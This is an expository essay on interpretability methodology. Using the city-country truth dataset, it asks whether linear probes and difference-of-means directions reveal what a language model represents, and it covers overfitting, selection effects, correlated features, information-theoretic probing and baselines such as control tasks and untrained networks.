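# Does a supervised direction show what a network represents, or only what a search could fit?

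## What a supervised direction is, and five reasons why it can match its labels

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output by computing long lists of numbers. Interpretability, a branch of machine-learning research, tries to work out what those numbers stand for. One of its most common methods starts from labelled examples. A researcher collects sentences that differ in some concept (true against false, honest against deceptive), runs the network on each, and records the numbers inside it. The researcher then searches for a line through the space of those numbers along which the two groups separate. The result is called a supervised direction because the labels guide the search. If the method works, researchers can use the direction to measure the concept in new inputs, and perhaps to change what the network does.

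However, separation alone is weak evidence that the network represents the concept and relies on it, because a direction can also match its labels for reasons that have little to do with the concept. We need some definitions to tell these cases apart.

### Activations, projections and two ways to find a direction

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, for each token position. In small models $d$ is in the hundreds and in large ones it can reach the tens of thousands. Layers then update these vectors one after another: attention layers move information between positions, and layers called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) work on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that no layer overwrites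 the vector. Each layer takes its input from the vector through a linear map and adds its output back in, so that after $\ell$ layers the vector at a given position is a plain sum,

$$h^{(\ell)} = e + o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_\ell ,$$

where $e$ is the token's starting vector and $o_k$ is the output of layer $k$. This running sum is the residual stream. An activation, in what follows, is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer and one position of an input.

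Researchers look for directions in the residual stream instead of inspecting individual coordinates because the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. Rotating the whole space, and adjusting every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A direction is a line in the space of activations, given by a vector $v$ of length one. The projection $p = v^\top h$ (multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results) measures how far the activation $h$ extends along it. A subspace is a flat region that several directions span.

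The running example comes from Marks and Tegmark (2023), *The Geometry of Truth*. They filled in the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" for cities of more than 500,000 people, leaving out city-states and cities that share a name. Each city gave one true statement and one false one, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China." Truth here means factual correctness, not honesty. For each statement, they recorded the activation at the closing full stop, where the network has already processed the whole sentence. In LLaMA-2-13B, one of the Meta models they studied, they used layer 15. They fitted directions on a random 80 per cent of the statements and kept the other 20 per cent, which came from the same distribution, for a held-out test.

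There are two standard ways to get a direction out of such data. One is to train a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts the label from the activation while the network itself stays frozen. With two classes the probe has the form

$$P(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and logistic regression picks the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that give the correct labels the highest probability. The direction is $w$. The other way needs no optimisation at all. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

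$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}.$$

The direction that best separates true from false statements can differ from the direction in which truth moves the activation, as an example with two coordinates shows. Suppose truth shifts the activation by $(2, 0)$ and falsehood by $(-2, 0)$. Suppose also that an unrelated feature, such as how famous the city is, adds $c \cdot (1, 1)$, with $c$ equal to $-3$, $0$ or $3$ equally often among true and false statements. The true statements then sit at $(-1,-3)$, $(2,0)$ and $(5,3)$, and the false ones at $(-5,-3)$, $(-2,0)$ and $(1,3)$. The difference of means is $(4, 0)$, which is the direction in which truth moves the activation. With the threshold at zero, it classifies only four of the six correctly, because fame also changes the first coordinate. Logistic regression, if trained long enough, converges to the direction $(1, -1)$ instead. The first coordinate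 minus the second is $2$ for every true statement and $-2$ for every false one, so fame cancels out and all six are classified correctly. But this direction is 45 degrees away from the one in which truth moves the activation.

Marks and Tegmark describe the general form of this situation and use it to argue for the difference of means, $\theta$. To classify new statements from the same distribution, they correct $\theta$ and score each activation $h$ by $\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} h$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations around their class means. The correction tilts the decision boundary away from the interfering feature. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the corrected direction matches the one that logistic regression finds given unlimited data. In the example, both $(1,0)$ and $(1,-1)$ are therefore reasonable candidates for "the truth direction". Truth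 pushes the activation along $(1,0)$, while $(1,-1)$ is the best direction for reading truth off the activation, and the two are easy to confuse.

### Linear probes and the linear representation hypothesis

The practice goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who worked with image classifiers. They attached a separate linear classifier to each layer, in the many-class form $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$. They compared these probes to thermometers placed at different points in the network, because the probes measure the network without changing it. Each probe is used to answer a question of the form "is there any information about this factor in this part of the model?"

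A linear probe tests whether a layer holds information in an accessible form. An unlimited probe would not, because information in the technical sense can never increase from one layer to the next, so such a probe would do at least as well on the raw pixels as on any later layer. Alain and Bengio illustrate the point by comparing a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump contains no less information, but a person could not quickly recognize the lion from it. Whether something is "decodable", meaning predictable from the activations, therefore always depends on the class of probe. Probing spread widely in language research, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews its uses and shortcomings.

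Behind the preference for lines there is also a conjecture about networks, the linear representation hypothesis. Its modern form comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. On their account an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions,

$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + x_3 W_3 + \dots,$$

where $x_i$ says how strongly feature $i$ is present and $W_i$ is the direction that belongs to it. The features themselves may be complicated functions of the input; only this last step is linear. Networks consist largely of linear maps, so a linear format is a natural one for them. The sum may even contain more features than the space has dimensions. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, and one feature's presence looks like a faint presence of others. Elhage and colleagues call the arrangement superposition and the side effect interference.

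The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis says that every feature a network uses has its own direction. This is hard to maintain, since Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list counterexamples such as days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The weak version says only that some features have directions, which is nearly impossible to refute because any counterexample can be treated as an exception. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is "not one hypothesis but a family".

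As a remedy, Lee and colleagues propose limiting the claim to a given model, layer, feature and distribution of inputs. In that setting, the network linearly represents the feature if some $W$ and $b$ exist for which the prediction $Wh + b$ has an expected error below a stated tolerance. A probe tests only this claim. Lee and colleagues separate it from the claim that the network uses the representation, which holds if a specified change to the representation produces the corresponding change in the output.

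The restriction to lines describes networks, but it also limits what a search can fit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a search with no such restriction can match almost any network to any algorithm. If so, a match found that way is no evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

### Five explanations of a good match

Suppose a direction fitted on the city statements separates the true from the false almost perfectly, and that pushing activations along it changes the network's answers. Five explanations are open, the last of which concerns only the pushing:

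1. The network represents truth along this direction and uses it.
2. Truth is decodable there, but the network does not use it.
3. The search fitted noise.
4. The search followed a correlate, a property other than truth that goes with the labels in this dataset.
5. The intervention created the effect that it was meant to reveal.

In the hopeful case, a network computes whether Baghdad is in China, stores the result along the direction, and uses it later. When the prompt is the statement followed by "This statement is:", the stored result determines whether the network continues with TRUE or FALSE. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on the philosophy of cognitive science for three conditions on a case like this. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in its task, and it must be possible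 for an activation to misrepresent the property. For example, suppose the network wrongly labels "The city of Baghdad is in Iraq" false. If the direction really is its representation of truth, one would hope to find that activation on the false side of the line, and to correct the answer by moving the activation to the true side. If the direction were merely correlated with truth, there would be no grounds for calling the activation mistaken.

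An activation can also contain information that nothing depends on. An earlier layer may compute whether the city and the country match, perhaps because that helps with other texts, while the later layers don't use the result. In the simplest case, the later layers take in the activation only through some matrix $M$ with $Mv = 0$. Then $M(h + \alpha v) = Mh$ for any $\alpha$, so moving the activation along $v$ doesn't change the output, though a probe can still read truth from $v$. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for brains and machines in *Use and usability*. A rat's brain might carry the texture of a maze's walls in an easily readable form even though the rat doesn't need it to look for cheese. They add that needs change with the task, since texture matters to a rat that wants to climb out. Similarly, a network might use its verdict on a city statement when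 a prompt asks for one, but not when the statement is simply part of a longer text.

Noise is the easiest of the five reasons to underrate. With 5,000 coordinates and 1,000 statements, some $w$ can almost always reproduce any set of labels, even random ones. Alain and Bengio warned that too many features could make a probe's measurements meaningless in this way. Testing on held-out statements catches the simplest cases, because a pattern that exists only in the training statements fails on new ones. The test is less of a safeguard when a researcher tries forty layers and reports whichever did best on the held-out statements, since the best score may be partly due to chance. Even a $w$ with a good held-out score contains some noise, because any direction estimated from a finite sample has a random part. That part may do little harm to classification but still matter a great deal when the same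 $w$ is used to change activations.

A held-out test from the same distribution cannot detect whether a probe has learned a correlate of truth instead of truth itself. Baghdad and Iraq appear together in text far more often than Baghdad and China, so a network might register only that two names are closely associated. In the city statements, close association and truth go together in both the training and held-out parts. A probe that measured association would therefore pass the test, and would start to fail only on sentences such as "The city of Baghdad is not in China", which is true even though its two names are weakly associated. Careful construction of the dataset removes some correlates in advance. Marks and Tegmark drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, so that a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than one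 ending in another country. Other correlates are harder to remove. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate what is true from what people commonly believe. A correlate can also be something the network really does represent and use. In that case an intervention may well work, and the researcher's only mistake is the name given to the direction.

That leaves the interventions themselves. A natural experiment is to take a true statement $A$ and a false one $B$ and give $B$'s activation the projection that $A$'s has, leaving everything at right angles to $v$ as it was:

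$$h_B' = h_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v .$$

The swap can make the network answer TRUE for $B$ through a route the network was not using before the experiment. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can happen. For the swap to work, the projection onto $v$ must differ between true and false statements, and movement along $v$ must be able to affect the output. A single direction can get these two properties from two unrelated components. One component differs between the statements but has no influence on later layers. The other can influence later layers but hardly varies on ordinary inputs, so it starts to matter only when the swap changes it. Makelov and colleagues call this second route a dormant pathway. The danger is greatest when the search itself looks for effects on the output, as in distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradients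 to find a subspace whose swap changes the answer in the way a hypothesis predicts.

These explanations can hold together, and a direction is probably a mixture. For example, the fitted $w$ might be $0.7\,t + 0.6\,a + n$, where $t$ is a direction for truth, $a$ is one for close association, and $n$ comes from accidents of the sample. On the city statements, the components along $t$ and $a$ rise and fall together, so the labels can't show how much of the match is due to each. The network may use $t$ only when prompted for a verdict, it may use $a$ all the time, and $n$ may happen to point partly along a dormant pathway. No single one of the five explanations would fully account for such a $w$, but one can ask which parts of it a given test would expose.

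### Two claims that come apart

Under Lee and colleagues' definition, a network linearly represents truth if some suitable direction exists. Saying that a particular direction $w$ is the representation is a different claim, because it singles out one candidate. A test that discredits $w$ therefore doesn't rule out a better one.

In the two-coordinate example, truth has the direction $(1,0)$, but logistic regression returns $(1,-1)$. Getting strange results from pushing activations along $(1,-1)$ would not show that the model has no representation of truth. With finite data, a search is likely to make this kind of error even when the model does represent the concept. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that factors that occur together with the concept in the dataset can contaminate the direction a search recovers.

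The problem also has a purely algebraic form. Let $u$ be any vector whose projection $u^\top h$ is the same for every statement in the dataset. Then $w$ and $w + u$ give every statement the same score, up to a constant that the offset $b$ absorbs. Testing on those statements therefore can't distinguish the two directions, but an intervention can, because adding $w + u$ to an activation also moves it along $u$. The statements in the dataset never differ along $u$, and we don't know in advance how the later layers will respond to that movement.

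So if a probe fails on sentences containing "not", that is strong evidence that its direction isn't the network's representation of truth, but much weaker evidence that the network doesn't represent truth at all. Showing that would require ruling out every direction at that layer, and even then the network could still represent truth at another layer or in a form that is not a line.

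## What theory says a search can find when the concept is absent

A search for a direction always returns one, whether or not the network represents the concept. We can use theory to predict how well that direction will fit the labels when the concept is absent. In the simplest case, the labels are unrelated to the activations.

### Perfect fits to arbitrary labels

Suppose a researcher takes 1,000 statements, records an activation of 4,096 numbers for each, and labels the statements true or false by tossing a coin. A linear probe will still separate the two groups without a single error. The probe has 4,096 weights and one offset to adjust, and it only needs to satisfy 1,000 equations of the form

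$$w^\top h_i + b = y_i ,$$

where $y_i$ is $+1$ for heads and $-1$ for tails. With more unknowns than equations a solution exists for any labels, provided the points are in general position: no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on up.

Cover's function-counting theorem, from 1965, covers larger samples too. It says that for $N$ points in general position in $d$ dimensions, a linear probe with an offset can produce exactly

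$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

of the $2^N$ possible labellings. The short proof in Orhan (2014), *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, adds the points one at a time. Take a labelling that some flat boundary separates, and add a new point. If one of the separating boundaries can pass exactly through the new point, then nudging that boundary either way gives the point either label, and one labelling becomes two. Otherwise the point can take only one label. A boundary that has to pass through a given point has one degree of freedom fewer, so the number of labellings that double is the count for one dimension lower. Repeating the step gives the sum. Orhan treats boundaries through the origin, and Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, explain that allowing an offset is equivalent to adding one dimension.

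For three points in a plane, the formula gives all 8 labellings. For four points, it gives 14 of the 16. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings give one label to one pair of diagonally opposite corners and the other label to the other pair.

For up to $d+1$ points, the sum includes every labelling. Beyond that, the share of labellings that are separable equals the chance that $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin give at most $d$ heads. When $d$ is large, this share drops suddenly as points are added. In 4,096 dimensions, a probe can fit every labelling of 4,097 statements, 98.5 per cent of the labellings of 8,000, half for 8,194, and about 1 per cent for 8,400. So a perfect fit to the training statements means little until there are roughly two statements per dimension. This threshold is only a guide for real activations. Reed and Marks note that two well-separated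 clusters stay separable however many points they contain, and that points not in general position can have far fewer separable labellings.

*Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) calls a new point ambiguous if one boundary that fits the training labels perfectly puts it on one side and another such boundary puts it on the other. With 1,000 statements in 4,096 dimensions, every new statement is ambiguous, because the probe could also fit any labelling of 1,001 statements. Its prediction for a new statement therefore depends on which of the many perfect boundaries the training algorithm happens to pick, not only on the training labels.

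Training accuracy is 100 per cent whether the labels are random or follow a pattern in the activations, but held-out examples can reveal the difference. If the labels come from coin flips, accuracy on new statements averages 50 per cent however the algorithm picks its boundary. If they follow a pattern, the algorithm may pick a boundary that reflects it, which raises held-out accuracy.

The held-out examples have to differ from the training examples in whatever the probe could memorise. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify features of a word's spelling, such as its last letter. They kept all examples of a given word on the same side of the train-test split, because a probe that had memorised individual words could otherwise have passed the test.

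### The best of many probes

Selecting the best of many probes can reintroduce noise. Suppose a researcher trains 400 probes, for example one for each combination of 40 layers and 10 token positions, and scores each on 100 held-out examples, half true and half false. Suppose also that the activations carry no signal and the probes' errors are independent. The number of correct answers for each probe then behaves like the number of heads in 100 fair coin tosses, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12} = 5$.

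A single probe has a chance of only 0.18 per cent of scoring 65 or more. But the chance that at least one of the 400 does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00176)^{400} \approx 0.51 .$$

The best of the 400 probes scores 64.7 per cent on average, almost three standard deviations above guessing. If a paper reported only this probe, with the significance level for a single test, the result would seem to be a real effect.

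Trying fewer probes helps less than using a larger test set. The best of 40 probes still averages about 61 per cent accuracy. With 1,000 held-out examples, the standard deviation falls to 1.6 points, and the best of 400 averages just under 55 per cent.

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) in LLaMA-7B. They used 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and ranked the heads by accuracy on a held-out fifth of the pairs. The best head reached 83.3 per cent. Always answering "false" would score about 56 per cent on this data, and picking the best of 1,024 signal-free probes on a test set of that size would add roughly five points, so selection can't explain the best head's score. But it could easily affect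 the order of heads with similar scores, and Li and colleagues used that order to decide where to intervene.

In practice, choosing the best layer often inflates accuracy less than the calculation suggests, because neighbouring layers hold similar activations and their probes make similar mistakes. Acharya and colleagues probed 12 layers in each of 16 models, with 800 examples per task. The layer with the best test accuracy was 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points more accurate, depending on the task, than a layer chosen without looking at the test examples.

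Choosing the layer on separate data also prevents that choice from inflating the evaluation results. Acharya and colleagues divided their examples into three parts, and for each part chose the layer using the other two. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a sweep over all 32 layers of a model that uses only training data, not the evaluation sets.

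A researcher can also keep all the comparisons and correct for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many regions without correcting for their number. The 2025 paper does something similar with the language model BERT, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. It tests whether the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews correlates with each of the main directions of variation at each layer. Without a correction, some of these correlations pass the usual threshold of $p < 0.05$, which about one in twenty comparisons would pass even if there were no real correlation. According to the paper, they would probably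 not survive a standard correction.

### A correlate that no held-out test can detect

More data and honest selection take care of noise, but they do nothing about a correlate. A model with two coordinates is enough to show why. Let the concept $c$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one. Let the correlate $s$ be $+1$ if the two names in the statement are closely associated, like Baghdad and Iraq, and $-1$ if they are not. The activation is

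$$h = (a\,c + \varepsilon_1,\; 3\,s + \varepsilon_2),$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent Gaussian noise with variance one. The number $a$ says how strongly the network represents truth. With $a=1$ it does represent truth, though three times more weakly than association. With $a=0$ it doesn't represent truth at all. In the training data $s$ always equals $c$.

The true statements then centre on $(a,3)$ and the false ones on $(-a,-3)$, with the same amount of noise in every direction. Correcting the difference of means for the covariance therefore doesn't change its direction, and the best weights are proportional to $(a,3)$. Hai and Li (2026) prove in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* that for two Gaussian clusters with the same covariance, no classifier, linear or not, ranks examples better than the corrected difference of means.

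Marks and Tegmark's argument for the plain difference of means doesn't solve the problem either. It applies to an interfering feature that varies independently of truth, such as a city's fame. Here the interfering feature varies with truth, and the difference of means is $(2a, 6)$, which is the same direction.

Applying the weights $(a,3)$ to an activation gives the score

$$a^2 c + 9 s + (a\varepsilon_1 + 3\varepsilon_2),$$

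and the probe answers "true" when the score is positive. The noise in brackets has variance $a^2+9$. On held-out statements from the same distribution, $s=c$, so the first two terms add up to $(a^2+9)\,c$. The probe makes a mistake only if the noise outweighs that, which means a deviation of more than $\sqrt{a^2+9}$ standard deviations in the wrong direction. Writing $\Phi(z)$ for the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$, the accuracy is

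$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{a^2+9}\right).$$

The accuracy is $\Phi(3.16) = 99.92$ per cent for $a=1$ and $\Phi(3) = 99.87$ per cent for $a=0$. In 10,000 held-out statements, we would expect about 8 errors for $a=1$ and 13 or 14 for $a=0$, a difference that chance could easily hide. A researcher would also have no way of knowing that association alone should produce 13 or 14 errors.

Now reverse the correlate, so that $s=-c$. The city statements with "not" come close to this, since the true ones are those whose names are weakly associated. The first two terms of the score now add up to $(a^2-9)\,c$, which has the wrong sign, and the accuracy of the same probe is

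$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a^2-9}{\sqrt{a^2+9}}\right),$$

or $\Phi(-2.53) = 0.57$ per cent for $a=1$ and $\Phi(-3) = 0.13$ per cent for $a=0$. Both probes get almost everything wrong. On data where $s$ and $c$ are independent, half the statements have $s=c$ and half have $s=-c$, so the old probes average the two results and score 50.2 and 50.0 per cent.

Refitting on that independent data distinguishes the two networks. The second coordinate now carries no information about truth, so any weight on it would only add noise. The best weights are therefore $(a,0)$, with accuracy $\Phi(a)$, which is 84.1 per cent if the network represents truth and 50 per cent if it doesn't.

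| Probe and test data | Truth represented ($a=1$) | Truth absent ($a=0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe, $s=c$ | 99.92% | 99.87% |
| Original probe, $s=-c$ | 0.57% | 0.13% |
| Original probe, $s$ independent of $c$ | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Refitted probe, $s$ independent of $c$ | 84.1% | 50.0% |

The directions found in both networks fail the reversed test, but the network with $a=1$ does represent truth. The search found the wrong direction in that network, since $(1,3)$ points 72 degrees away from the coordinate that carries truth. The reversed test can therefore show that a direction is bad, but not that the concept is absent. Showing absence requires a new search on data where the concept and the correlate vary separately.

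A probe can also do well on the reversed test while relying partly on association. If the activation were $(3c + \varepsilon_1,\, s + \varepsilon_2)$, with truth as the stronger feature, the probe's weights would be $(3,1)$. It would score 99.4 per cent on reversed data, even though a quarter of the total weight would be on association. A probe's accuracy under a shift depends on the relative strength of the two features, which nobody knows beforehand.

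Correlated features also contaminate directions outside this toy model. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of photographs in which cows mostly stand on grass. A classifier trained to recognise a grassy background may partly rely on the cow's horns. The direction for "grass" then contains some "cow", so removing it from the activations also removes some of the information about cows.

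Even a failed refit doesn't prove that the concept is absent. With $a=0.1$, the best possible accuracy on the independent data is 54 per cent, but on 100 held-out examples chance alone moves the score by about five points either way. Hai and Li study this problem in probes for gender and other demographic attributes. They measure performance by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

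In their opening illustration, a probe scores a perfect 1.0 on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". On a hundred sentences that seldom mention gender, the same probe on the same model scores 0.55, statistically no better than guessing. They argue that such a result should be called "underpowered", not "unbiased". By their formula, detecting a signal half as strong takes four times as many examples.

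### Information and ease of extraction

A more powerful probe would not settle whether a concept is in the activations, for a reason that information theory makes precise. Alain and Bengio warned that information cannot increase from one layer to the next. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) later used this point in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* to argue against the usual way of choosing probes and, in a sense, against probing itself.

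If probing means finding out how much a representation $R$ tells us about a label $T$, they argue, then the natural measure is mutual information,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains of it once we know the representation. A probe's average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, can never be lower than $H(T \mid R)$. So subtracting that error from $H(T)$ gives a lower bound on the information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complicated it is. The familiar worry that a complex probe might "learn the task" by itself disappears, because there is no difference between learning the task and extracting the information.

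The trouble is that we know the answer before training anything. The representation is a function of the sentence $S$, so $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$. Pimentel and colleagues add a mild assumption, that no two sentences produce exactly the same representation. Then one could in principle work back from the representation to the sentence, no information is lost, and

$$I(T;R) = I(T;S).$$

Pimentel and colleagues study BERT and grammatical labels, but their proof doesn't depend on either. An activation at the end of "The city of Baghdad is in Iraq" carries exactly as much information about the statement's truth as the sentence does. A sufficiently powerful probe could reconstruct the sentence and check it against city locations it had learned from the training labels. It would do this just as well on meaningless codes. If every sentence received a different random vector, those vectors would contain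 the same information as the best language model's activations. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that "a perfect probe provides insights about language and not about the actual representations".

The mathematics is hard to dispute, but Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show that real probes don't measure mutual information. They trained deep neural probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, once from BERT's representations and once from fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. BERT's representations determine both the word and its context, so in theory they contain at least as much information as the fastText vectors. Yet in six of the eleven languages the estimated mutual information was no higher for BERT, and in Turkish it was lower by 4.2 per cent of the total uncertainty. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training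 good probes on limited data.

That suggests the reply: the interesting question is how easily a probe can extract the label. Pimentel and colleagues accept this themselves, and end by urging researchers to define ease of extraction properly. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) had by then proposed a definition. It fixes a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear ones, and replaces each uncertainty with the lowest error that a member of the family can achieve:

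$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R).$$

If the family of predictors contains every possible predictor, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If it doesn't, processing can create usable information. For example, an encrypted message may have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but it becomes useful only after someone decrypts it.

The square from Cover's theorem gives an example. Take two cities and two countries. Let the first coordinate be $+1$ for Baghdad and $-1$ for Paris, and the second $+1$ for Iraq and $-1$ for France. A statement is true when the signs match, so the true statements sit at opposite corners of the square, which is one of the two labellings that no line can produce. The two coordinates determine the truth of every statement, but a logistic linear predictor does no better than assigning each statement a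 probability of one half, so the usable information is zero. Now suppose the next layer multiplies the two coordinates and stores the product. The mutual information stays the same, but the usable information rises from zero to one bit. A linear probe that succeeds at this second layer and not at the first has detected the result of a comparison made between the two layers.

Usable information also fits probing better in other ways. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) points out that ordinary information theory assumes the true distribution is known, so training examples can neither add information nor mislead. Real probes learn from examples, and examples in which $s=c$ mislead them badly.

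The drawback is that every answer now depends on the family of predictors. Pimentel and colleagues mention one reason to prefer a simple family: later parts of the network could easily use whatever a simple probe can extract. This doesn't show that they do use it. It is also unclear how simple the family should be, and researchers have tried other measures of ease, such as a probe's selectivity (its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on arbitrary ones) or how short a description of the labels can be, given the activations. *Conditional probing* (2021) instead measures how much usable information a representation adds to a chosen baseline.

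However, measuring ease of extraction does not solve the problem of correlates. In the two-coordinate model with $a=0$, the network doesn't represent truth, but a linear probe extracts truth with 99.87 per cent accuracy on the training distribution. Truth would count as very easy to extract by any of these measures.

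## Baselines: arbitrary labels, untrained networks and simpler predictors

A probe's accuracy means little until we know what accuracy to expect if the network weren't responsible for it. Researchers estimate this by repeating the experiment with one change. They can replace the real labels with arbitrary ones, replace the trained network with an untrained one, or predict the labels directly from the text without using the network.

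### Arbitrary labels

Coin-flip labels are a poor baseline for a held-out test, because accuracy on new examples averages 50 per cent however capable the probe is. A better baseline has a pattern that carries over to new examples but is unrelated to the concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built such a baseline for part-of-speech tagging, where a probe must give each word one of 45 labels, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of these labels at random, in roughly the proportions of the real labels. If "ran" gets the label for adjectives, it keeps that label in every training and held-out sentence.

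A probe can learn a control task, in which each word has an arbitrary label, only by identifying the word each activation belongs to and memorising that word's label. It can then do well on new sentences, as long as their words occurred in training. Accuracy on the control task therefore measures a kind of memorisation that an ordinary held-out test doesn't catch. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the arbitrary ones.

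Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs (recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time). They compared linear probes with MLP probes, which put a layer of nonlinear units between the activation and the label. These are their results for ELMo's first layer, on held-out sentences from the same collection as the training sentences:

| Probe | Real labels | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
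|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the arbitrary one, so nearly all the gain from its extra capacity is memorisation. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that switches off random units during training, didn't help; the large MLP's selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1. The MLP also often mislabelled names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural, a mistake the linear probe made much less. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP picked up signs of plurality and signs of being a name separately, and combined them itself.

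High selectivity rules out one version of the noise explanation, in which the probe gets its score by memorising a label for each word. Low selectivity doesn't show that the information is absent. The first and third rows of the table use the same ELMo activations, so the bigger probe can't have removed their information about parts of speech. Its selectivity of 4.5 means only that it could have scored well without that information. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the large MLP had a selectivity of −0.7 but was 3.3 points more accurate than the simpler probe. The extra accuracy could come from information that the simpler probe can't reach, or from capacity alone.

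Comparing selectivity between networks or layers is complicated because the control score also depends on the activations. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe scored 96.6 per cent on the real labels, slightly below the first layer, but its selectivity rose to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to individual words being harder to recognise there, so the probe has to rely more on something else. When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced a trained model with a random one, accuracy on the control task dropped substantially. A difference in selectivity may therefore reflect how easily a probe can recognise words rather than how well the network represents grammar.

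Pimentel and colleagues add that the control task needs no learning in the usual sense. A lookup table with no trained parameters can solve it by returning each word's training label, or the most common label for words that weren't in the training data. The task tests for this one shortcut, and a probe might use others.

A probe can have high selectivity even if it reads only a correlate of the target property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity to mean that "the representation genuinely encodes the target property". The two-coordinate model of the city statements is a counterexample. A matching control task would give each city a random label. The model's activations contain only truth and association, so a probe can't identify the city and scores 50 per cent on this task. When the network doesn't represent truth at all ($a=0$), the probe still scores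 99.87 per cent on the real labels by using association. Its selectivity is therefore almost 50 points, close to the maximum.

### Untrained networks

The second kind of baseline replaces the trained weights with random ones and keeps the same labels, inputs, architecture and probe. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, ran this comparison on LSTMs. They used parts of speech and supertags, a set of 1,327 labels that describe how a word can combine with its neighbours. They trained MLP probes on all the labelled sentences and then on 1 per cent of them. They also included a lookup table, which gives each word the label it most often had in training.

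| | Part of speech, all labels | Part of speech, 1% | Supertags, all labels | Supertags, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained language model, best layer | 96.9% | 94.8% | 93.1% | 83.9% |
| Untrained LSTM, first layer | 93.7% | 74.5% | 85.4% | 60.9% |
| Lookup table | 89.9% | 81.8% | 71.6% | 62.3% |

With all the training labels, an untrained network came within about 3 points of the language model on parts of speech and scored almost 14 points above the lookup table on supertags. With only 1 per cent of the labels, it scored below the lookup table on both tasks.

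This is less strange than it looks, because random weights do not produce random outputs. An untrained network still gives each word a fixed vector and treats the same sentence the same way every time. Suppose one layer multiplies its input $x$ by a square matrix $W$ of random Gaussian numbers. Such a matrix is invertible with probability one. If a direction $w$ could read the label from $x$, then $u = (W^{-1})^\top w$ can read it from the output, because

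$$u^\top (Wx) = w^\top W^{-1} W x = w^\top x .$$

Anything linearly decodable before the layer is still linearly decodable after it, although a probe may need more examples to find $u$. Nonlinear steps break this exact result but usually preserve some of the information. In a transformer, the residual stream also helps preserve it by carrying each token's starting vector forward as one term of the sum.

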